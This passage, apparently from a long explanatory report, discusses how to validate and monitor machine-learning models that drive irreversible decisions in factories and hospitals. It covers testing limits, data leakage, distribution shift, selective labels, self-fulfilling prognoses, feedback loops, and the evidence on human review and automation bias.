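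Another approach is to have several teams write separate versions of a program and use the majority answer. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, independently, two or more will fail together only about 3 times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program were run on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every version. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails only on a random tenth of those. Each version then fails once in 1,000 runs. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together once in a million runs, but because the same inputs are hard for both, they fail together once in 10,000. Models trained on the same data probably share hard cases too.

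Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that seldom receive new inputs. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the testing would take only 16 days. Many industrial models also receive inputs slowly, and a computer can score millions of stored cases overnight. But testers also need millions of different cases with known outcomes, which a plant rarely has.

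### Comparing 97% with one in a billion

The National Academies compare an accuracy of 97% with a required error rate of one in a billion. The 97% is a share of photographs. It may count a photograph as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses, a common way of scoring this test. The National Academies give no unit for the required rate, but limits this low are usually per hour. Littlewood and Strigini quote a limit for airliners of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation, not counting software faults. Their later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), describes such requirements as "per hour, or per cycle".

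An error rate per prediction can look very different when converted to a rate per hour. A camera system that classifies 10 images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so a 3% error rate means about 1,080 wrong labels an hour. If every wrong label caused a catastrophe, a limit of one catastrophe in a billion hours would require an error rate of about 3 in 100 trillion images. The classifier's error rate is about a trillion times higher than that. Comparing 3% directly with one in a billion ignores the difference in units and gives a factor of 30 million. For a model with the same error rate that makes one prediction a day, the factor would be about 1.2 million.

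The figures also count different events, since most wrong labels are harmless and a car that photographs the same pedestrian ten times has several chances to recognise him. But the errors may cluster in the most dangerous conditions. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes Thomas Dietterich, a member of the committee behind the National Academies' report, as saying that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, particularly where the risk is high.

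So nobody can calculate the true gap from these two numbers. The National Academies' conclusion that safety cannot depend on the classifier alone still holds, because even a perfect score on 50,000 images would only show that the error rate is below 6 in 100,000.

For irreversible decisions, the most useful unit is usually errors per decision, because an organisation can multiply it by the number of decisions to get the expected number of errors. If 1 in 1,000 decisions to scrap a lot is wrong, a factory that scraps 500 lots a year destroys a sound one about every two years. If 500 decisions a year to withdraw life support had the same error rate, a patient who might have recovered would die about every two years.

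### Evidence other than more trials

One reply to the argument against testing is that engineers have other evidence about a system besides its test results. Littlewood and Strigini accept this but show how strong that evidence would have to be. In a simple version of their formula, prior belief counts as extra failure-free hours of testing. After a failure-free test of 1,000 hours, an engineer would need a prior belief worth 999,000 hours to reach even odds that the system will run another million hours without failure. A good record seldom justifies a belief that strong. For example, if a team's last ten projects all met their reliability target and the next one is similar, the probability that it will meet its target is 11/12, or about 92%.

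Engineers may also have some evidence but not enough to say how likely every possible failure rate is. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, let them state only what they can defend, then find the belief consistent with that statement that gives the worst prediction. For example, an engineer might be 90% sure, from the way her team built a model, that it fails in at most 1 case in 10,000, and be unable to say anything more. Before any testing, the worst possibility is a 10% chance that the model always fails, which makes the probability of getting through 1,000 cases without a failure 81%. After 3,000 trials without a failure, that probability is at least 89%. The worst starting belief now assigns the 10% to a failure rate of about 1 in 2,500, which is high enough to cause failures later but low enough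 that 3,000 trials could have missed it.

More trials could never raise her guarantee above 90.5%, because her statement allows a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. That limit is too cautious after 100,000 clean trials, since a system with that failure rate would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through them without a failure. To get more from the trials, she would have had to say beforehand how likely she thought rates below 1 in 10,000 were. If she had instead treated every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the answer would have been 99%. But *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which applies the conservative method to neural networks, warns that such a uniform starting belief adds unjustified assumptions and can be dangerously optimistic.

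Mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. Researchers can prove that small changes to an image will not alter a network's answer, but the National Academies say these methods work only on networks orders of magnitude smaller than leading image models. They add that such proofs often cannot describe realistic changes, such as different weather.

The most practical reply is to design the system so that less depends on the model. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that assessors should never assume a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety software. About 30,000 trials without a failure could support that figure, and separate protection has to provide any further reduction in risk. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler advise keeping the number of interacting parts low enough for engineers to analyse. A factory can reduce its dependence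 on a model by letting it send batches to a quarantine shelf but not to the crusher.

### Rows of data and independent trials

All these formulas assume independent trials. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can change the result significantly, and a data file usually has far fewer independent trials than rows. Suppose a plant has 200 readings from each of 50 bearings, and the model makes no serious error on any of them. If all 10,000 readings were independent, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 0.03%. But if the model tends to misjudge either all of a bearing's readings or none, the plant has only about 50 independent trials, and the bound is about 6%.

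How developers divide the data matters for the same reason. Picking test rows at random repeats the jet-engine mistake by putting the same bearings in both the training and the test data. The model can then match each bearing to its vibration pattern in the training data and output whether it failed, which it can't do for a new bearing. The split should match the claim the plant wants to make. Developers should hold back whole machines for a claim about new machines, and whole plants for a claim about new plants. For a claim about next year, they should train on data up to a certain date and test on later data. With a random split, the model could learn about a new supplier from December's records and then appear to predict November's defects.

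Leakage occurs when training or testing uses information that nobody will have when the model makes a real prediction. A lot's record might include a code for a second inspection, which inspectors order only when they already suspect a defect. A model that relies on the code will look excellent on old records but do badly in use. Leakage also occurs when developers use the test data to choose inputs or pick the best of many models. If 20 models each have a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 and their errors are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass 3,000 trials without an error.

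To find leakage, developers can check when each input was first available, search for duplicate cases and see how far the score falls on machines whose data was kept out of training. They can also remove the most influential input and test again. A surprisingly good score is a reason to run all of these checks.

Some misleading patterns remain however a plant splits its own data into training and test sets. If workers photographed all the defective lots under one lamp, the model may learn to recognise the lamp. The National Academies call this shortcut learning and note that explanations of which inputs a model used can help find it, though checking them takes a lot of work. External validation, which tests the model on sites, machines or patients not used to build it, is more likely to expose the problem. When the chest X-ray model was tested at a new site in Hanoi, more than half of its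 positive findings were false. But each new site is only one trial of whether the model works at new sites. If it succeeds at ten hospitals, the upper bound on the share of similar hospitals where it would fail is still 26%.

### Simulating rare events

Simulation can be used to test a model on failures that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. A power company could simulate 10,000 grid faults of a known kind and find that its model misses 20 of them, or 0.2%. To estimate how often the model would miss a real fault, the company has to multiply that share by how often such faults occur, which it cannot learn from the simulation. If one occurs every 10,000 hours, the model would miss one about every 5 million hours. If faults are ten times as common as the company thinks, the model would miss one about every 500,000 hours.

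The calculation also leaves out faults nobody thought to simulate. If such a fault occurs once in a million hours and the model always misses it, the real failure rate is at least five times the calculated one, however many simulations the company runs. A model may also learn features of the simulator that real equipment lacks. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, list the transfer of models from simulation to real systems among the questions that newer AI systems raise for engineers.

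### From old records to limited use

A plant can introduce a model in stages, so that early mistakes do less damage than later ones would. It can first run the model on past cases (a retrospective test), then on live data while nobody sees or acts on its output (a silent trial). In the next stage, limited use, people act on the output in a small part of the operation, preferably in ways they can undo.

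| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Errors on past cases, and differences between machines, sites or periods | Problems with live data, and conditions missing from the records |
| Silent trial | Late, missing or altered inputs, and accuracy under current conditions | How staff respond to the output, and what their actions lead to |
| Limited use | Whether staff understand the output, and whether acting on it helps | Very rare errors, and what would have happened without the action |

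A silent trial often needs to be long. If a factory makes 100 lots a week and about 1% are defective, a 30-week trial would cover 3,000 lots but only about 30 defective ones. Even if the model caught all 30, it might still miss up to 10% of defective lots in the long run. The factory also has to find out the true condition of each lot. If it scraps some lots under its old rules without testing them, it cannot tell whether the model was right about those.

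For limited use, the factory could quarantine every lot that the model flags and have inspectors open it. How long this takes depends on the decision threshold. For a threshold of 10%, 18 weeks could be enough. The rival model described earlier would flag about 30 lots in that time, and if 12 of them were defective, that would be ample evidence. To show that at most 1 scrapped lot in 1,000 was sound, the factory would need a model that flagged almost nothing but defective lots, or about one lot a week. Inspecting 3,000 flagged lots would then take nearly 60 years. The factory would have to open every flagged lot throughout, because it cannot learn whether a lot was defective after crushing it unopened.

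## How can a model be checked once its predictions decide what happens?

A model that passed every test before use still needs checking afterwards. The process it predicts may change, so that earlier test results no longer apply. People also act on its predictions, and their actions may prevent them from learning whether a prediction was right. Collecting recent outcomes solves much of the first problem but not the second, because some of the outcomes needed to check the predictions never occur.

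### When conditions change

Distribution shift can affect a model's inputs or the relation between the inputs and the outcome. Suppose 10% of a plant's bearings run hot in winter. A hot bearing has a 20% chance of failing within a month, any other bearing has a 1% chance, and the model predicts these chances correctly. In summer 30% of the bearings run hot. The overall failure rate rises from 2.9% to 6.7%, but the model's prediction for each bearing is still correct, because only the share of hot bearings has changed. Statisticians call this kind of change in the inputs covariate shift.

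Now suppose the plant switches to a more heat-resistant grease, and hot bearings fail only 8% of the time. The temperature readings look the same, and the model still predicts a 20% chance of failure for hot bearings. If the plant replaces bearings when their predicted risk exceeds 10%, it will replace parts that it should leave alone. This change in the relationship between temperature and failure is called concept drift, although some researchers use the term for any distribution shift.

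A monitor can detect a change in a model's inputs without waiting for outcomes. If 10% of bearings usually run hot, a sample of 400 independent readings will contain between 28 and 52 hot ones about 95% of the time, so 70 would be a clear sign of change. A model with 100 inputs is harder to monitor, because 100 separate tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, produce five false alarms on average. Analysts therefore often condense the inputs into a few numbers and run a single test on those.

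An alarm from such a test shows only that something has changed. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of chest X-ray models, distinguishes between changes that a test can detect, changes that affect the information a model uses, and changes that make its predictions worse. The test would raise an alarm over the summer heat, though the model is still right, and miss the new grease, which has made the model wrong.

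Correcting a model for the wrong kind of change can do harm. Suppose the average predicted risk of a defect doubles on a production line. Twice as many lots may be defective, or a camera may have started taking darker pictures. If the defects are real but the plant blames the camera and halves every prediction, it will ship bad lots. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites research in which mistaking a change in the base rate for a change in the inputs, or the reverse, led to recalibration that made the probabilities worse.

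### Waiting for outcomes

To detect concept drift, a plant needs the true outcomes, or labels. The CUSUM chart, a standard tool for this, adds up errors over time. Suppose a plant wants at least half of its alarms to be correct. Inspectors open every flagged part, adding 0.5 to a running total for each false alarm and subtracting 0.5 for each correct one, but never letting the total fall below zero. If 70% of alarms are correct, the total usually stays near zero. If only 30% are correct, it grows by an average of 0.2 per alarm and reaches a limit of 5 after about 25 alarms. A lower limit would detect the drift sooner but cause more false warnings of drift.

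Labels often arrive late. A prediction that a bearing will survive the month takes a month to confirm, and a chip factory may learn about a defect only when a customer returns the chip. A plant that makes 10 irreversible decisions a week and waits eight weeks for each outcome will make about 80 more decisions before it sees the first result. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical models, recommends monitoring the inputs, the predicted risks and the model's confidence until labels arrive, and periodically retesting the model on new cases. But this monitoring can miss concept drift, as with the air-quality sensor whose winter readings looked normal.

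### How models decay over time

*On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments* (Jourdan, Sen and colleagues, 2021) measured this decay on data recorded over 36 months. The data came from an industrial test rig at the University of California San Diego rather than a production line, but they include problems that factories also have, such as ageing sensors. In each of 13,910 runs, 16 sensors responded to one of six gases, which the model had to identify. The researchers trained seven kinds of model on half of the runs from the first 10 months, checked them on the other half, and tested them on the remaining 26 months.

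Accuracy fell sharply for all seven models. They were well calibrated on the first 10 months and much less so afterwards. Calibration held up best for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Support vector machines, which draw a boundary between categories, and deep ensembles came next. The random forest's confidence also fell most clearly as its accuracy declined, so a plant could have used it as a warning. Jourdan and colleagues suggest that the members of a forest or ensemble disagree more when the data change because each has learned slightly different details of the training data.

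A good calibration score in the first 10 months did not show which model would stay calibrated. The score also somewhat overstated how well calibrated the models were, because the researchers split those months at random. The ranking may not apply elsewhere. When Lawal and colleagues tested engineering models in new conditions in 2026, methods based on decision trees were among the worst.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to study how a model decays and how to repair it. The model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. A monitor checked for shifts without labels by running old and new records through a classifier and testing whether the two sets of outputs differed. It found no shift when it compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data,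 but a 14-day moving window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. An industrial plant that tests only large blocks of data could miss a short disruption in the same way.

Updating the model whenever the monitor detected a shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals, and better than leaving it unchanged during the pandemic. But the researchers simulated all this on old records. No doctor saw the predictions, so they could not affect who died, as they can once doctors act on them.

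### Selective labels

When a prediction leads a factory to scrap a lot, an operator to replace a bearing or a doctor to stop a treatment, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Researchers use the term selective labels when a decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains the best-known example, from Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017). A court can find out whether a defendant released before trial commits another crime, but not whether a detained defendant would have done so if released.

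Suppose a factory makes 1,000 lots. Its model flags 100, which the factory crushes unopened, and 9 of the 900 lots it ships turn out to be defective. The factory knows that 99% of the lots it shipped were sound. But the PPV could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the sensitivity anything from 0 to 92%, depending on how many of the crushed lots were defective. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) states that, in general, nobody can determine a model's average error from such data without further assumptions.

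Doctors have known a version of this problem, called verification bias, since at least 1983. Suppose a test detects 80 of 100 patients with a disease. If doctors confirm the diagnosis in everyone who tests positive but check only a tenth of those who test negative, the records will contain 80 detected cases and 2 missed ones. The test's sensitivity will appear to be 98% when it is 80%. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which studies the prediction of heart attacks and related emergencies from heart tracings, warns that doctors' judgement and available resources also affect who gets a definitive test.

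A simple rule can have the same effect as a model. In July 2025, the Association of American Railroads (AAR) and the railroads lowered the wheel-bearing temperature at which a railcar must leave service from 200°F to 170°F, according to AAR's *East Palestine Fact Sheet* (2026). The new limit applies when a trackside detector measures that temperature and the bearing is confirmed to be hotter than others. This may well prevent accidents, but few bearings will now stay in service long enough at 180°F to fail, so a model trained on the new records could learn that 180°F is safe.

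### Self-fulfilling predictions

Suppose 100 patients have the same severe illness, and 30 would survive with treatment but only 5 without it. A model gives each patient a 5% chance of survival, so the hospital withholds treatment and 5 survive. The model looks perfectly calibrated, even though using it led to 25 deaths that treatment would have prevented.

The 5% figure was correct for untreated patients but badly wrong for treated ones. To decide whether to treat, the hospital needed the figures both with and without treatment, because the benefit of treatment is the difference between them.

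Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* that in such a case, researchers cannot use even the correct predictions as evidence that the model is accurate. All 95 deaths look like correct predictions, but only 70 of these patients would have died anyway, and the records do not show which 70.

The error can also pass to a new model. Suppose the hospital tests a replacement in a silent trial, where the new model's predictions don't affect care but doctors still act on the old model's. The replacement will appear right if it also predicts death for the 25 patients, and wrong if it predicts that they would survive with treatment.

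Mertens and colleagues also worry that experience may gradually make doctors more pessimistic. Doctors see the bad result when they continue treatment because of a mistakenly hopeful prediction, but they never find out about the mistake when they withdraw treatment because of a mistakenly hopeless one. A factory's feedback is similarly uneven, because it gets complaints about bad batches it shipped but none about good batches it crushed.

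### Why good scores can accompany harm

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can harm patients while its discrimination stays the same or improves. In their main example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer, then decides to limit it to patients with the best predicted survival. The model predicts worse survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours.

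As an invented example, suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 of those with fast-growing ones are alive after six months, and the model's AUROC is 0.60. When the new policy withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, only 20 of them are alive after six months. Twenty more patients have died, but the AUROC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

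In this setting, the policy changes the treatment of only one group. The AUROC rises when the gap between the groups widens, either because the patients expected to do well do better or because the others do worse. Evaluators can tell which happened only if they know how the hospital treated patients before the policy.

| Who gets treatment under the new policy | Who got it before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
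|---|---|---|---|
| Patients expected to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients expected to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

So a fall in the AUROC may be a sign that the model is helping patients, and a hospital that withdrew the model because of it could be ending a policy that saved lives. The table applies only when there are two groups of patients, the previous policy treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients has not changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues intend it for judging afterwards whether a model did harm, not for replacing a proper trial.

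They also prove that if a model was calibrated on past data and is still calibrated after people start acting on it, then for each kind of patient either the treatment has stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20% survived, so a calibration check would have revealed that something had changed.

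The patients with a 5% prediction do not contradict this result. If the hospital used to treat such patients, 30% of them survived, so the model was badly calibrated before anyone used it. A test on those records would have exposed the error. If the hospital already withheld treatment, the model was calibrated both before and after it came into use. It caused no extra deaths, but it made a harmful practice look justified.

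A model that is calibrated both before and after it starts guiding treatment can still be useful. A treatment with no effect on survival may cause pain and use up scarce beds, so it would be valuable to identify correctly when to stop it. Calibration can also help check whether stopping was safe. If a hospital used to treat everyone, and the model was calibrated then and remains calibrated after treatment stops, stopping has not changed average survival among patients with the same prediction, though it could have helped some of them and harmed others.

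### What happens when the model learns from its own effects

Retraining on recent data, the usual answer to distribution shift, can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical model that helps decide who gets ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, the developers retrain the model on the new records, and it predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. If ECMO has improved in the meantime, nobody will notice, because these patients never receive it.

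The opposite feedback loop occurs when acting on a prediction prevents the predicted outcome. Suppose a model gives 100 patients with sepsis a 40% chance of dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give them fluids and hydrocortisone, and only 20 develop it, so the model appears to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. If the developers recalibrate the model to predict 20% for such patients and the threshold for treatment is 30%, doctors will stop treating them and the rate will return to 40%. Likewise, if a plant replaces every bearing with a certain vibration pattern, a retrained model may learn that the pattern is harmless.

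Balcarcel and colleagues recommend recording how often clinicians follow a model's advice. If the model seems to have become less accurate and clinicians often follow its advice, the apparent drop may mean that the treatment is working. If they mostly ignore the advice, distribution shift is a more likely explanation.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

The table compares five remedies for three irreversible actions.

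| Remedy | Scrapping a lot | Replacing a part | Withdrawing treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teardown | Practical before crushing | Practical, but does not show when the part would have failed | Autopsy gives limited evidence |
| Random audit | Usually cheap | Acceptable if a failure would be safe and affordable | Unethical if the poor prognosis is credible |
| Randomised introduction | Practical with enough lots | Slow if failures are rare | Sometimes possible, but slow and expensive |
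| Causal estimate | Impossible if the rule has no exceptions | The same | Requires similar patients who received different treatment |
| Retraining without influenced cases | Leaves out the lots most likely to be defective | Leaves out the riskiest parts | Leaves out the sickest patients |

**Teardown** means taking apart a removed part to see whether it was faulty. In 2002, railroads and manufacturers inspected 186 wheel bearings that an acoustic detector had flagged, according to TTCI (2003), an AAR subsidiary. Many bearings flagged by rail detectors have no defects, according to Railway Age. These detectors are sensors with alarm limits, not learned models, but teardown works the same way for both. Opening only flagged parts gives the share of them that are faulty (the PPV). To find out how many faults the detector misses, inspectors also have to open some parts it did not flag.

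Taking a bearing apart can reveal a crack, which shows that the bearing was damaged but not whether it would have failed within a month. Teardown is therefore better for checking a prediction such as "this lot is defective" than a prediction of when a part will fail.

**Random audits** exempt a few randomly chosen cases from the model's decision so that they can be checked. Suppose a factory that scraps 600 lots a year opens 60 of them, chosen at random, and finds that 6 are sound. It can estimate that 10% of all the lots it scraps are sound, with a 95% range of about 4% to 20%. The choice must be random, because inspectors who picked the lots where the decision to scrap looked most doubtful would overestimate the share that are sound. The factory would have scrapped these lots anyway, so it pays only for the inspections, and it can save the sound lots.

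Auditing a prediction by leaving the suspect part in service costs more. At the earlier costs of 100 for replacing a sound part and 900 for a failure, auditing a part with a 20% chance of failing adds 100 to the expected loss. Auditing parts at the 10% threshold adds nothing to the expected loss and checks the probabilities that matter most, but it does not show whether predictions of 80% are right. No operator should leave a part running if its failure could kill someone.

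The same objection applies to patients. Mertens and colleagues, writing about coma after cardiac arrest, say that the only straightforward way to check a prediction of a poor outcome is to continue treatment. If the prediction is credible, continuing treatment risks leaving the patient in the condition that the patient and family wanted to avoid.

In a **randomised introduction**, some teams or hospitals, chosen at random, use the model and others do not. The difference in average outcomes shows whether using the model helps, even though nobody can tell which individual predictions were wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test. Randomising teams or hospitals can be ethical even when randomising individual patients would not be, provided nobody yet knows whether patients do better with the model.

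Such trials must be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 30% to 25%, researchers would need about 1,250 patients in each group, and more if patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues add that planning and running a trial can take several years, and the model may be out of date by then.

**Causal estimates** use cases where people have already made exceptions to the usual decision. Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 5% chance of survival, and half of them are younger and half older. Doctors continue treatment for 20 of the younger patients, of whom 8 survive, and for 5 of the older ones, of whom 1 survives. The raw survival rate with treatment is 9 out of 25, or 36%, but younger patients make up 80% of those treated and only half of the whole group. To correct for this, each treated younger patient is counted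 as 2.5 patients (50 / 20) and each treated older patient as 10 (50 / 5). The corrected estimate is (8 × 2.5 + 1 × 10) / 100, or 30%.

This method, called inverse propensity weighting, assumes that the analyst knows everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors continued treatment for patients who looked stronger in ways missing from the records, the estimate will be too high. The estimate can also depend on very few people. One more survivor among the older patients would have raised it to 40%.

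Weighting also requires that every kind of patient had some chance of being treated. If the hospital withholds treatment from all patients with a 5% prediction, there are no treated patients with that prediction to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for selected samples often fail here even when the records are complete. It proposes filling in some of the missing outcomes using cases on which experts decide consistently. That may be reasonable for obvious defects, but in medicine it could train the model on a mistake the experts share.

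*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses disagreement between decision-makers. If one inspector scraps lots above a 10% risk, another scraps only those above 30%, and lots are assigned at random, the lots that the second inspector keeps show what happens between 10% and 30%. There is no evidence above 30% because both inspectors scrap those lots.

Monitoring has to allow for treatment too. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors could give high-risk patients a follow-up appointment, which can prevent readmission and so makes the observed positive predictive value (PPV) too low. A monitor that did not adjust for the appointments ranged from the fastest at detecting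 a shift to among the slowest. Assigning appointments partly at random sped up detection only when the shift affected patients who got one, because doctors seldom gave appointments and randomising produced more such cases.

**Retraining without influenced cases** prevents a model from learning from its own effects, but the excluded cases are not a random sample. If a plant leaves out every bearing it replaced, the new model will learn mainly from bearings the old one classified as safe. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls training only on accepted cases a naive solution. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving influenced outcomes less weight instead. That reduces the bias, but each of the 25 avoidable deaths would still count partly as a correct prediction.

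It is better to find similar cases that the model did not influence, such as those from before it was introduced or from sites that do not use it. For patients in a coma, Mertens and colleagues recommend working with researchers in countries where doctors rarely withdraw treatment or are not allowed to. Even then, resources and the quality of intensive care differ between countries, so a 30% survival rate in one country may not apply in another.

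## Does human review catch wrong predictions?

Organisations that doubt a model often have a person check its predictions before anyone acts on them. This review can add more errors than it removes. Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions, of which 300 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong ones, or 180, but also overturns 2% of the 9,700 correct ones, or 194. That leaves 314 errors, 120 from the model and 194 from the reviewer, which is 14 more than the model made alone.

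In general, let e be the model's error rate, c the share of wrong predictions that the reviewer corrects and w the share of correct predictions that she overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

With an error rate of 3%, review reduces the total number of errors only if c is more than 32 times w. Here c is 30 times w. If the reviewer still corrected 60% of the errors, she would have to overturn fewer than 1.86% of the correct predictions for review to help.

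Reviewers have a harder time improving on a more accurate model. If only 30 of the 10,000 predictions were wrong, the same reviewer would correct 18 of them but add 199 new errors, leaving 211, about seven times as many as the model made alone.

Review can still save money if the errors it corrects cost more than the errors it introduces. Suppose every model error is a defective batch passed as sound, which costs $900,000, and every reviewer error is a good batch scrapped, which costs $100,000. The reviewer's corrections then save $162 million and her mistakes cost $19.4 million. If the two costs were reversed, her corrections would save $18 million and her mistakes would cost $174.6 million.

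A plant can also limit the harm a reviewer does by letting her stop an irreversible action but not start one. Suppose the model recommends scrapping 1,000 batches, of which 100 are good. At the same rates, she stops the scrapping of 60 good batches and 18 bad ones. If all 78 go to a quarantine shelf for an accurate test at $10,000 each, the plant spends $780,000 and saves $6 million worth of good batches. Each bad batch she stops by mistake costs the plant only a test. But her veto doesn't catch the bad batches that the model passes.

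### Do people and models do better together?

The largest body of evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

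Hedges' g is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People working with a model did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the model alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). On tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a reviewer does, the gap with the better of the two was −0.27.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that used the same procedure for several tasks:

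| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The formula shows how this can happen with equally accurate AI. People would reach 69% if, for example, they corrected 40% of the wrong predictions and overturned 20% of the right ones, and 90% if they corrected 68% and overturned 2%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

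The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and by October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 results bear on the second comparison, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have misread some papers; the researchers checked only 30 at each step, which they call a sanity check. Still, the two analyses found the same pattern in almost entirely separate sets of studies.

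Real data from a trial with lung pathologists allow a rough version of the opening calculation. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compared diagnoses that pathologists made with and without a model's prediction. In 5,264 assisted readings, 477 diagnoses changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong, which raised accuracy from about 83% to 91%. But the model's prediction was wrong in only 120 of these readings. If the diagnoses and the predictions were judged by the same standard, the model alone would have been right about 98% of the time, and the pathologists rejected at least 340 correct predictions.

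The rise from 83% to 91% is the relevant result for a hospital that will not let a model diagnose alone. But these pathologists were a weak check on the model's errors. In 93 of the 120 readings where the model was wrong, their final diagnosis apparently matched the model's.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence or their own judgement would have led them to the right answer. Someone who agrees with a wrong prediction isn't necessarily showing this bias, because they might have made the same mistake alone. In 81 of those 93 readings, the pathologist had also been wrong without the model, perhaps because the same samples were hard for both. In the other 12, the pathologist's diagnosis went from right to wrong.

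Researchers first described the bias in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Participants with a reliable but imperfect automatic aid missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed wrong recommendations that their instruments contradicted. Monitoring instruments is closer to a control-room operator's work than reading X-rays is, but the experiment did not measure how often experienced plant operators make these mistakes.

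Most of the recent experiments involve clinicians. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious each image looked after seeing a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
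|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because part of it reflects the help radiologists got from correct ones. Isolating the harm requires comparing wrong predictions with no prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes. When the model was wrong, they chose correctly 62% of the time without seeing its prediction and 50% of the time after seeing it. They chose more unnecessary treatments (55%, up from 40%) and missed more necessary ones (41%, up from 31%).

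Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial paper reports average scores of 73.3% for this group and 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Since the errors affected only half the cases, the difference in those cases may have been about twice as large.

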